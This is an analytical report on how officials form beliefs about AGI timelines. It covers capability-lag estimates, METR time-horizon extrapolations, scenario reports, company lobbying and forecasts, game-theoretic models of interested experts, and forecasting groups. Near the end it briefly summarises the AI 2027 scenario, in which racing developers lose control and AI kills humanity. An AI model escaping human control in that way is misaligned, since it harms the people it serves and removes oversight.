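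DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private programming test built by CAISI, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, so the private result deserves more weight. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results. It has some incentive to rate Chinese models poorly, because it is part of a department that promotes American industry. In NIST's 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it judged DeepSeek behind on both cost and performance. But in 2026 it reported that V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, which makes it harder to accuse CAISI of simple bias.

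Britain's AISI found a smaller gap on cyber tasks alone. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro and another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind closed models, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The British and American figures can both be right because they cover different skills.

This lag may be more useful to a planner than a predicted date for AGI. If a dangerous ability first appears in a closed American model in January, and the lag stays between four and eight months, anyone may be able to download a model with a similar ability between May and September. The lag covers only released models, and laboratories in both countries may have better ones they have not released.

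### From a trend to a date

METR produces the best-known trend in general software ability, and AISI compares its own cyber trend with it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with 50 percent reliability. *Measaring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR updated its tests on 20 November 2026. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

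Suppose an official wants to know when models will complete month-long tasks. The wait is

*t* = *D* × log₂(*target length* / *current length*),

where *D* is the doubling time. Take a work week as 40 hours and a month as 160, start the clock on 20 November 2026, and assume that the work-week figure refers to 50 percent reliability and that growth stays exponential. The target is four times the current length, which is two doublings, or 7.2 months. The answer is late June 2027.

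The time until models reach a one-month horizon also depends on the doubling time and the required reliability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period from 2019 and 89 days for the period since 2024. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent reliability but only 25 minutes at 80 percent. If that ratio of about 5.5 still holds, today's models with a work-week horizon at 50 percent have an 80 percent horizon of a little over seven hours, about 4.5 doublings short of a month. The table's 99 percent column is only an illustration, because METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Extending METR's type of curve to 99 percent gives a current horizon of under ten minutes, about ten doublings short of a month.

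| Doubling time | 50% reliable | 80% reliable | 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024, as of January 2026) | May 2027 | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | June 2027 | March 2028 | December 2029 |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | December 2027 | April 2029 | April 2032 |

The dates span almost five years, even though they all assume that the exponential trend continues. They depend more on the reliability required than on the doubling time assumed. A company that can check programs and discard the ones that fail may accept 50 percent reliability, but the operator of a power grid would not.

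The starting point is uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried, but that a plausible systematic error in the human timings could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift each date by about four months. The timings are least reliable for the longest tasks. In METR's January suite, people had done only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

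The statistician William Fithian questions whether each doubling of AI time horizons is equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), he found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so models could cross that range quickly. A doubling time that includes this crossing may overstate how fast horizons will grow afterward. This concern applies to the trend since 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes, but less to growth measured entirely above half an hour.

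A month-long horizon would also fall well short of AGI under most definitions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Most of the tasks are software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Work that requires judgement is harder for models. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

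In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that horizons derived from test scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own work, at 80 percent reliability. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, which would move the projected date from March 2028 to September 2029. The delay would be longer if real-world horizons also grow more slowly, as Naam finds they did at OpenAI between June and October. Private forecasters' more elaborate models use the same data and have the same problem.

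### Reports that leave the date open

Other official bodies respond to this uncertainty by setting out several possible futures. The most international effort is the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, and an advisory panel with members nominated by some 30 governments reviewed it. The report treats three paths for AI progress to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off, for example because of a shortage of data or energy. It could also continue at its recent rate, or accelerate sharply if AI begins to speed up AI research. The report does not favour one of these paths, and it makes no policy recommendations.

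This restraint helps people who disagree about pace sign one document, but it also means a minister can believe almost anything about 2030 without contradicting the report. The report is more useful for identifying what would settle the disagreement, since officials can watch for shortages of data and power or for signs that AI is accelerating research. An annual report goes out of date quickly. In the month the 2026 edition came out, AISI cut its estimate of the cyber doubling time almost in half. Bengio's team has started issuing shorter updates between editions, which should help.

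The UK Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, went further in separating planning from prediction. It wrote five scenarios for 2030 around the time of the Bletchley Park AI summit in November 2023. The scenarios differ in how capable AI is, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In "AI Disappoints", the technology has advanced only a little beyond the chatbots of 2023 and investors have lost patience. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a company launches a system that it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The other three involve unpredictable autonomous systems, widespread job losses, and a "Wild West" of misuse.

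The office attached no probabilities to the five scenarios. Officials can use them to check whether a policy, such as a retraining scheme or a safety law, would still make sense in each one, but deciding how much to spend on preparing for one scenario over another also requires estimates of how likely each one is. Scenarios also need revising as evidence arrives. The models of late 2026 already exceed the abilities that "AI Disappoints" allowed for 2030, although the slow adoption and disappointed investors it describes remain possible.

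## How AI companies influence official expectations

Officials who want a predicted year for AGI can readily get one from AI companies, but not from the public work of intelligence agencies, testing institutes or scenario writers. The companies know more than anyone else about the most advanced systems because they have unreleased models, and they stand to gain or lose a great deal from what governments do.

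### Two letters to the White House

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should include. NITRD, the federal coordination office that handled the request, published 10,068 responses. Two of them, from leading developers, show how a company can present a forecast to a government.

Anthropic (2025) told the White House in a letter of 6 March that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It defined the term as a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any computer interface a person can, work by itself on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. This standard is more demanding than many definitions of AGI, and officials can check whether a system meets much of it.

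Anthropic was less careful about stating its uncertainty. It wrote on the first page of its letter that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. In a summary of the letter on its website, Anthropic said it expected such systems to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed the date to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had written in that essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

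These are different forecasts. "As soon as" marks the early end of a range of possible dates and is compatible with a 10 percent chance. The website version puts most of the probability within a few months. An official who read only the summary would form a much firmer belief than one who read the second page of the letter. Anthropic may not have intended this, since people usually cut hedges first when they shorten a text.

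OpenAI's letter followed on 13 March. In it Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote that America's AI sector "approaches artificial general intelligence" and that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". His covering argument gives no date for AGI. The only future year in it is 2030, China's target for AI leadership, but a hurried reader could easily take that as the deadline for AGI too. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) quoted an OpenAI letter to the same White House office to illustrate a story of a race to AGI that it called powerful but misleading.

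Lehane implicitly forecast the pace of AI progress. He wrote that computers once took 20 years to beat people at a newly introduced test, then five, and now one or two, and that OpenAI saw no reason for this to stop soon. He also wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each further step in ability requires a fixed multiple of the resources used for the last one, perhaps ten times as much, so the formula is also an argument for building a great many data centres.

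Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for more electricity and faster adoption of AI across the federal government, but they otherwise drew different conclusions from the prospect of AGI. Anthropic wanted the government to keep its AI testing institute and tighten controls on chip exports, including the H20 chip that Nvidia had designed for China. OpenAI wanted relief from state AI laws, copyright rules that let it keep training on protected works, and export rules designed to win foreign markets for American AI. Both could argue that a short timeline made their requests necessary, so an official who accepts a company's predicted date for AGI still has to judge its policies separately.

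It is hard to tell how much the letters achieved. When the administration published its plan in July 2025, Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, though it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. OpenAI got less than it had asked for on state laws. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome AI rules, but it also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws". Overlap between a letter and the plan is weak evidence of influence, because thousands of others also wrote in and the administration had wanted more power plants before anyone told it that AGI was near.

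In its letter, Anthropic also requested three things that would change how the government forms its beliefs about AI: channels between AI laboratories and intelligence agencies, quicker security clearances for industry staff, and a higher priority for intelligence on rivals' AI. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 includes versions of the first two. If Congress passes it, agencies will learn more from the companies and depend on them more.

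### Meetings, previews and money

Company leaders also speak to governments in person. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to Congress in 2023 that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong". Testimony is on the record and lying to Congress is a crime, but a forecast that turns out to be mistaken is not a lie.

Private meetings leave far fewer records. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the New Yorker reporters Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz recount what former national security officials told them: on his many visits to the Biden White House, Altman encouraged the administration to regulate AI more heavily and complained that its executive order did not go far enough. Less than two months after President Trump took office, OpenAI was asking for a "purely voluntary" federal framework and protection from state rules. Farrow reports that Altman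 attributes such shifts to changing circumstances, but Farrow thinks Altman often tells people what they want to hear. Whatever the reason, officials in the two administrations heard quite different advice from Altman, who knew the technology's course unusually well.

News of a briefing can shape expectations before the briefing happens. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) described a news report that Altman would privately brief Trump administration officials at the end of the month. Unnamed sources in government and at AI companies said a significant advance was coming, and OpenAI staff had reportedly told friends they were "jazzed and spooked". Altman then complained that "twitter hype is out of control again".

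Companies can also influence officials' expectations by showing them a model. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding software vulnerabilities (Chiou, 2026, *European Commission in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic about access to AI models*). The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model, but those talks were at an earlier stage. A working model is better evidence than a prediction, but the company chooses which model to show, when, and to whom. A government that wants to see the next model therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Access also came up in June at a summit lunch with G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies, where Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that it was in both American and European interests for Europeans to be able to use the best models safely, Reuters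 reported.

Some official advisers come from the industry. The Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which has a large stake in AI. In early June 2026, the Commission said he would suspend his work on several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ends in March 2027 (Agence Europe, *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place*, 2026). Suspending these formal duties can't do much about what he already believes after years in the business, which may be why the Commission wanted him. A few days later, four campaign groups called on the Commission to revoke his appointment (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission to revoke AI*, 2026).

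Spending on lobbying is easier to count. OpenAI reported $1.76 million in federal lobbying for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Campaign funding was soon much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stricter rules. These disclosures show how much a company spent and which bills or candidates it cared about, but not what its lobbyists said about timelines.

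### How three executives' forecasts became the Commission's

In one case, documents connect company statements to an official's forecast. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, delivered on 20 May 2025, von der Leyen (2025) recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we" thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said.

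The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind that sentence. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission eventually supplied its sources. According to the ICCL, they were statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies train their models on.

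On 10 November the ICCL published a letter from 73 scientists asking von der Leyen to withdraw the claim (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). The signatories called her sources "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (text reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). A Commission spokesperson replied that it was not predicting human-level AI next year, only observing that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). That reply is hard to reconcile with von der Leyen's words "we expect this to happen already next year", although her use of "approach" leaves some room for it.

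The switch from "they" to "we" probably did more harm than the choice of sources, because the speech presented three executives' expectation as the Commission's own. Listeners would naturally assume that the Commission's experts had done some analysis, and a foreign government compiling European views on AI could record the sentence as an official belief. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) quotes a similar passage from the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission wrote that the next frontier models were "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities" towards AGI, without naming who expected it.

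Better evidence was available in the survey by Grace and colleagues, published more than a year before the speech, which had found a wide spread of dates and a sharp move towards earlier ones. Those findings would have supported the spokesperson's claim about older forecasts, and they would have served von der Leyen's purpose as well as "next year" did. She was arguing for a more flexible budget, because the EU allocates 90 percent of the current one in advance, and wide uncertainty about when AI will reach human level is itself a good reason for flexibility.

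Her critics called the forecast both unscientific and inaccurate. The charge of inaccuracy looks weaker now, because many people would say that models able to do a week's worth of software work are approaching human reasoning, even if they still fall short as employees. The forecast's wording is too loose to settle whether it was right, but the complaint about its sourcing doesn't depend on how it turned out.

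The ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had answered a request for documents with at least one link generated by ChatGPT, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*.

### Why interested experts are hard to use

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from an expert who has an interest in the decision. Their model assumes that the expert's advice is "cheap talk," meaning that it affects both parties only through the decision.

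Suppose *θ* measures how urgently the approach of AGI calls for action, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as urgently as possible). A company knows *θ*, while an official knows only that every value is equally likely. The official has to choose a level of response, *a*, wants it to equal *θ*, and suffers a loss of (*a* − *θ*)². The company wants a somewhat stronger response, so its loss is (*a* − *θ* − *b*)², where *b* is its bias. Both sides know *b*.

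The company can't credibly report the exact truth. If the official believed its numbers, a company with a bias of 0.1 that knew the truth was 0.5 would report 0.6. The official would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would then report 0.7, and so on until the numbers conveyed no information. Only coarse messages are credible, each covering a range wide enough that the company has no reason to send a different one.

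With two messages, "not soon" and "soon", the scale splits at some point *x*. On hearing "not soon" the official chooses the middle of the lower range, *x*/2, and on hearing "soon" the middle of the upper one, (1 + *x*)/2. A company that finds the truth exactly at *x* must be indifferent between these responses, so its preferred response, *x* + *b*, has to lie halfway between them. This gives

*x* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

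At *b* = 0.1 the split falls at 0.3. At *b* = 0.25 it reaches zero, the lower range vanishes, and nothing the company says is informative. With more messages, each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it, and they all have to fit between 0 and 1. The largest possible number of messages is therefore the largest *N* for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

| Bias *b* | Most messages that can carry information | Where the scale splits |
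|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | none |

These are upper limits, because an official may also ignore the company altogether. But doing so can waste useful information. At a bias of 0.1, hearing which of the two messages applies cuts the official's average squared error by 63 percent. "Not soon" is the more informative message, because it places the true value between 0 and 0.3, while "soon" places it anywhere from 0.3 to 1. Officials therefore have more reason than usual to listen when a company that gains from urgency plays it down, as Altman did with his remark about hype.

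Unlike the official in the model, real officials don't know the company's bias, *b*, which makes their problem harder. A company may want AGI to seem close when it needs power lines and further away when legislators are drafting a safety law. But real officials can ask more than one expert, an advantage the official in the model lacks.

Asking several experts helps if their interests conflict. The economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001 that, in a similar model with two experts who speak in turn, consulting the second always helps when the two lean in opposite directions and never helps when they lean the same way. The three executives the Commission cited all gain when governments take AI more seriously, so citing three was little better than citing one. But on export controls, Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and Anthropic wants to stop those sales, so an official could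 learn a good deal from hearing them argue.

Reputation also gives companies a reason to forecast carefully, because they talk to governments year after year and may not want to lose credibility. This reason is strongest for short-term forecasts. By the time anyone can check a ten-year forecast, the executive who made it and the minister who heard it will probably both have left their posts. Anthropic's forecast runs to the end of 2027, soon enough for the officials who received its letter to hold it to account.

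Companies can also offer evidence that others can check. Anthropic told the White House that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become more capable of supporting parts of biological weapons development, and said that exercises with the American and British testing institutes had validated this. An official could ask those institutes to confirm it. Officials have no similar way to check a claim about what a company will build in two years, but they can ask which internal results led the company to that date.

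### Whose interests AGI talk serves

Some critics think the problem extends beyond bias in individual forecasts. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry's power, argues that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", because almost any sacrifice now seems justified if a technology will soon cure cancer and fix the climate. AI Now says this promise keeps investment flowing into data centres and gives governments an excuse to neglect the effects AI already has. It thinks warnings of catastrophe often have the same effect, because they also portray the technology as all-powerful.

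In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) offers an explanation of why the promise of AGI lasts. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints. "Deep hype" concerns a transformation of civilisation at some undefined future time, so nobody can yet show that it is false. The term "AGI" is also vague enough that investors, engineers and ministers can each read their own hopes into it. Belsunces Gonçalves sees venture capital as the main driver, since its investors back companies long before those companies make a profit and need a story about the future to justify the price.

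The paper's argument describes some talk about AGI well. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once defined AGI in a contract as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits, which is probably not how officials understand the term. But the paper is a theoretical analysis of public statements, so it can't show whether the people who made them believed them. Its argument also fits poorly with a forecast like Anthropic's, which has a date and a clear definition, so it can be checked later.

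AI Now's own historical example suggests that governments, and not only companies, can inflate official expectations of AI. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, drawn by the promise of new military abilities and afraid that Japan would dominate AI. AI Now describes the programme as a recognised failure. Governments may find companies persuasive partly because the companies tell them what they already want to hear.

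Critics also appeal to expert opinion. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) cites a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey does not support the title, because respondents judged whether scaling would work, not when AGI would arrive. Someone who thinks AGI needs a new idea may also think that the idea will come soon. The survey is also from early 2025, a long time ago in this field.

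Defenders of the companies can argue that a firm spending billions on data centres because of a forecast presumably believes something close to it. Marantz put OpenAI's latest fundraising at $122 billion and said that, as far as he could tell, the company was still losing money. OpenAI therefore has a real stake in its forecasts, though much of the money at risk belongs to investors, whom the forecasts helped to persuade. The spending is also better evidence that the company expects large profits than that it expects AGI by a particular year.

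The record of company forecasts is mixed. Anthropic predicted systems that could work by themselves for hours, days or even weeks, and in software this has largely come true within the predicted window. Its prediction of Nobel-level ability across most disciplines is much more demanding and has another year to come true. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any human by around the end of 2025. A year after that date, models still disappoint as employees, so they do not meet this description. Counting only the hits or only the misses can make the companies look more or less reliable than they have been.

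A motive for saying something is not evidence that it is false. Almost any position on AI suits somebody, and critics brought a charge of regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the industry, even against the call for a slowdown in September 2026. For a listener, what matters is how much more likely a company would be to make its forecast if it were true than if it were false. Suppose that an official puts the chance of AGI within three years at 20 percent, and thinks that a company would say "soon" 90 percent of the time if this were right and 60 percent of the time if it were wrong. Hearing "soon" should then raise the official's estimate to

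(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27 percent.

If the company would say "soon" in any case, an official's estimate should stay at 20 percent rather than fall, as estimates tend to when people react against hype. But an official who has no estimate is likely to adopt the company's.

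## Forecasters, think tanks and scenario writers

Officials who would rather not rely on AI companies for an AGI date can ask outside forecasters. These include academics who survey AI researchers, websites that pool predictions, large think tanks and a few small nonprofits. Most of them don't sell AI, but nobody can check their AGI forecasts until AGI arrives, and AI companies hold much of the evidence that would improve them.

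### How outsiders make a forecast

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues cover four quantitative methods and find serious faults in each.

| Method | What forecasters do | What they got | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Ask AI researchers for dates and probabilities | 2047 for machines that beat people at every task (2023 survey) | Wording can move the answer by decades, and experts on AI are not experts on forecasting |
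| Forecasting platforms and markets | Pool many people's forecasts and reward accuracy | About 2033 (the Metaculus platform, early 2026) | Questions need a checkable event, which is usually easier to reach than AGI, and rich traders can move a thin market |
| Compute models | Estimate how much computing human-level AI needs, then project when developers will have it | About 2050 in the best-known model of 2020, about 2030 with newer data | Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody has systematically replicated the models |
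| Trend extrapolation | Extend a measured trend, such as the length of task AI can complete | Week-long tasks between late 2026 and the late 2020s | A trend line can't foresee a breakthrough or a plateau, and developers train towards whatever tests people track |

METR's November 2026 results, which put the best models' time horizon at about a work week, match the early end of the trend forecast. Other forecasts have done worse. According to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* from If Anyone Builds It, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. That year, a quarter of an expert panel gave AI only a 30 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous questions in mathematics,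 by 2040. AI had solved one by November 2026.

Sarma and colleagues are somewhat reassured that dates have moved earlier under several methods, which they call independent. "Independent" seems too generous, and they acknowledge elsewhere that forecasters and laboratories share social networks, which can make them all wrong in the same direction. Ajeya Cotra, who built the best-known compute model, now works at METR, which measures the best-known trend. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario AI 2027, ranked first in RAND's own forecasting programme when the scenario came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. A shift in dates shared by people who know one another and read the same charts is weaker evidence than several separate confirmations.

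A narrative scenario follows one plausible path month by month, so that readers can see how one event might lead to the next. But every added detail makes the whole story less likely. A chain of ten steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, has only an 11 percent chance of happening as told.

### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, moved one of the best-known AI forecasts sharply earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only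 even odds of such an AI arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Their main reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that a composite test score for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports. METR also guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On those numbers, AI alone multiplies the pace of progress by

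1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7,

which matches the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. If AI were responsible for only 40 percent, the figure would be about 1.4. METR said plainly that the 80 percent was a guess. The redactions in its public report also cover the evidence it used to rule out faster growth in computing as the cause.

Lifland and colleagues used several models, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Even in the most aggressive version of their main model, the chance of such a large acceleration by November 2026 had been below 4 percent. A surprise of that size is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model. The team explored why its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. It published quickly and warned of possible errors, though it thought these very unlikely to change the main result.

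A second sign of acceleration came from OpenAI. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, and they measure its errors as a loss,

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, and *N* is the number of pieces. Lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of this measure, which he wants rival developers to share as a basis for common safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, then analysed the record for METR. It covers 13 models tested on text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

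The steep line may have a more ordinary cause than AI starting to speed up its own development. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that a model it finished around March 2026 then combined the research accumulated in that time. If so, the line is steep because the company was catching up, and it should flatten. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it.

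Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code on request. Two broader indices of capability show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in a note of 5 December that models may differ in how well they use additional output. METR calls this a hypothesis. Nobody yet knows how to turn the loss figures into a date for AGI.

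Such forecasts had reached the defence press by 19 November, when Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’*, in which Croxton (2026) reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. As in Anthropic's letter, "as soon as" gives only the early end of a range.

Kapoor and colleagues published their case for expecting slower effects on the same day as the AI Futures Project's update. They criticise the view, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies, that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle between a new ability and its effects on society. They call this view technological determinism. They don't dismiss the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and are founding a research organisation, STABL, partly to study it. The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would therefore not refute their case, but AI doing most office work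 by 2028 would make it hard to defend.

Evidence on how much AI helps people at work is so thin that both camps can cite it. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial from early 2025 in which experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI tools but believed they were 20 percent faster. A later METR study found speed-ups of 4 to 20 percent, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's employees estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as fast at coding. The trial suggests that such self-reports can't be taken at face value, but the tools it tested are now very old.

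### How forecasts reach officials

RAND addressed its review mainly to American policymakers, but written reports are only one way to reach them, and probably not the most persuasive. On 18 September 2025, about 80 people met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu and experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes forecasts ranging from this decade to twenty years away, as well as the view that AGI is too incoherent or distant to deserve policymakers' attention yet. The participants broadly agreed that this uncertainty strengthened the case for early planning, which was easier to agree on than a date and commits a government to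 much less.

War games let officials act out a forecast. RAND ran exercises in 2024 about the day after AGI arrives, and the AI Futures Project runs tabletop exercises with people from public policy, according to the EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*. Acting out a crisis may well leave a stronger impression than reading about one. But the designers choose how fast the imaginary AI improves, so a player who comes away alarmed has learned what would follow from the designers' timeline, not whether that timeline is right.

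People also bring their expectations about AI into government when they take jobs there. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows with AI expertise in congressional offices and federal agencies. Ben Buchanan left Georgetown University for the Biden White House and became its AI adviser. Dean Ball left the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, for the Trump White House in 2025 and helped write the AI Action Plan. A president who appoints different people will hear different forecasts, even if the evidence has not changed.

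### AI 2027 and the vice president

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario AI 2027 with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company automates programming and then AI research, China steals its model, and the company reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills humanity. In the other, the Americans slow down enough to keep control.

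The year in the title was earlier than some of the authors expected. Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer, an early step in the scenario, was 2030. Sarma and colleagues note that by the end of 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. In April 2026 he moved his median for AI that could replace a company's programmers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A ministry can't redraw a five-year plan every few months to follow such revisions, even though forecasters ought to make them when the evidence changes.

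AI 2027 is unusually easy to score because it contains so many specific predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August the AI Futures Project put it at 70 to 90 percent. The forecasters are grading their own work, though they publish the data behind their estimates. The scenario was less accurate about what a government would come to believe about the technology. It had China's leaders recognizing the importance of AGI in mid-2026, merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing compute, which the forecasters concede does not seem to have happened.

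Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. The paper describes a scenario in which racing China ends in catastrophe, but when asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He was fairly relaxed about jobs and expected AI to make workers more productive more often than it replaced them. Two months later, the administration titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*. Vance may have understood the scenario, which takes the rivalry seriously, and been influenced by it. Still, his answers show that a senior official can read a forecast without adopting its date or its recommendations.

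### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the relationship between the two countries, used its first recommendation to ask Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It defined AGI as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies the highest priority rating.

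The recommendation gave no date for AGI and no evidence that China had a similar programme. The report's chapter on technology described China's progress in AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries. This progress is good evidence of a broad technological rivalry, but a country can pursue all four without trying to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. At the time, he was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. He later joined the Trump administration as an under secretary of state.

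The original Manhattan Project also began with a belief about a rival, its founders' fear that Germany was ahead. Allied investigators discovered late in the war that the Germans had never come close to a bomb. The precedent can support either side. The fear was reasonable given what was known in 1941, but the main reason for building the bomb had disappeared by the time the United States had one.

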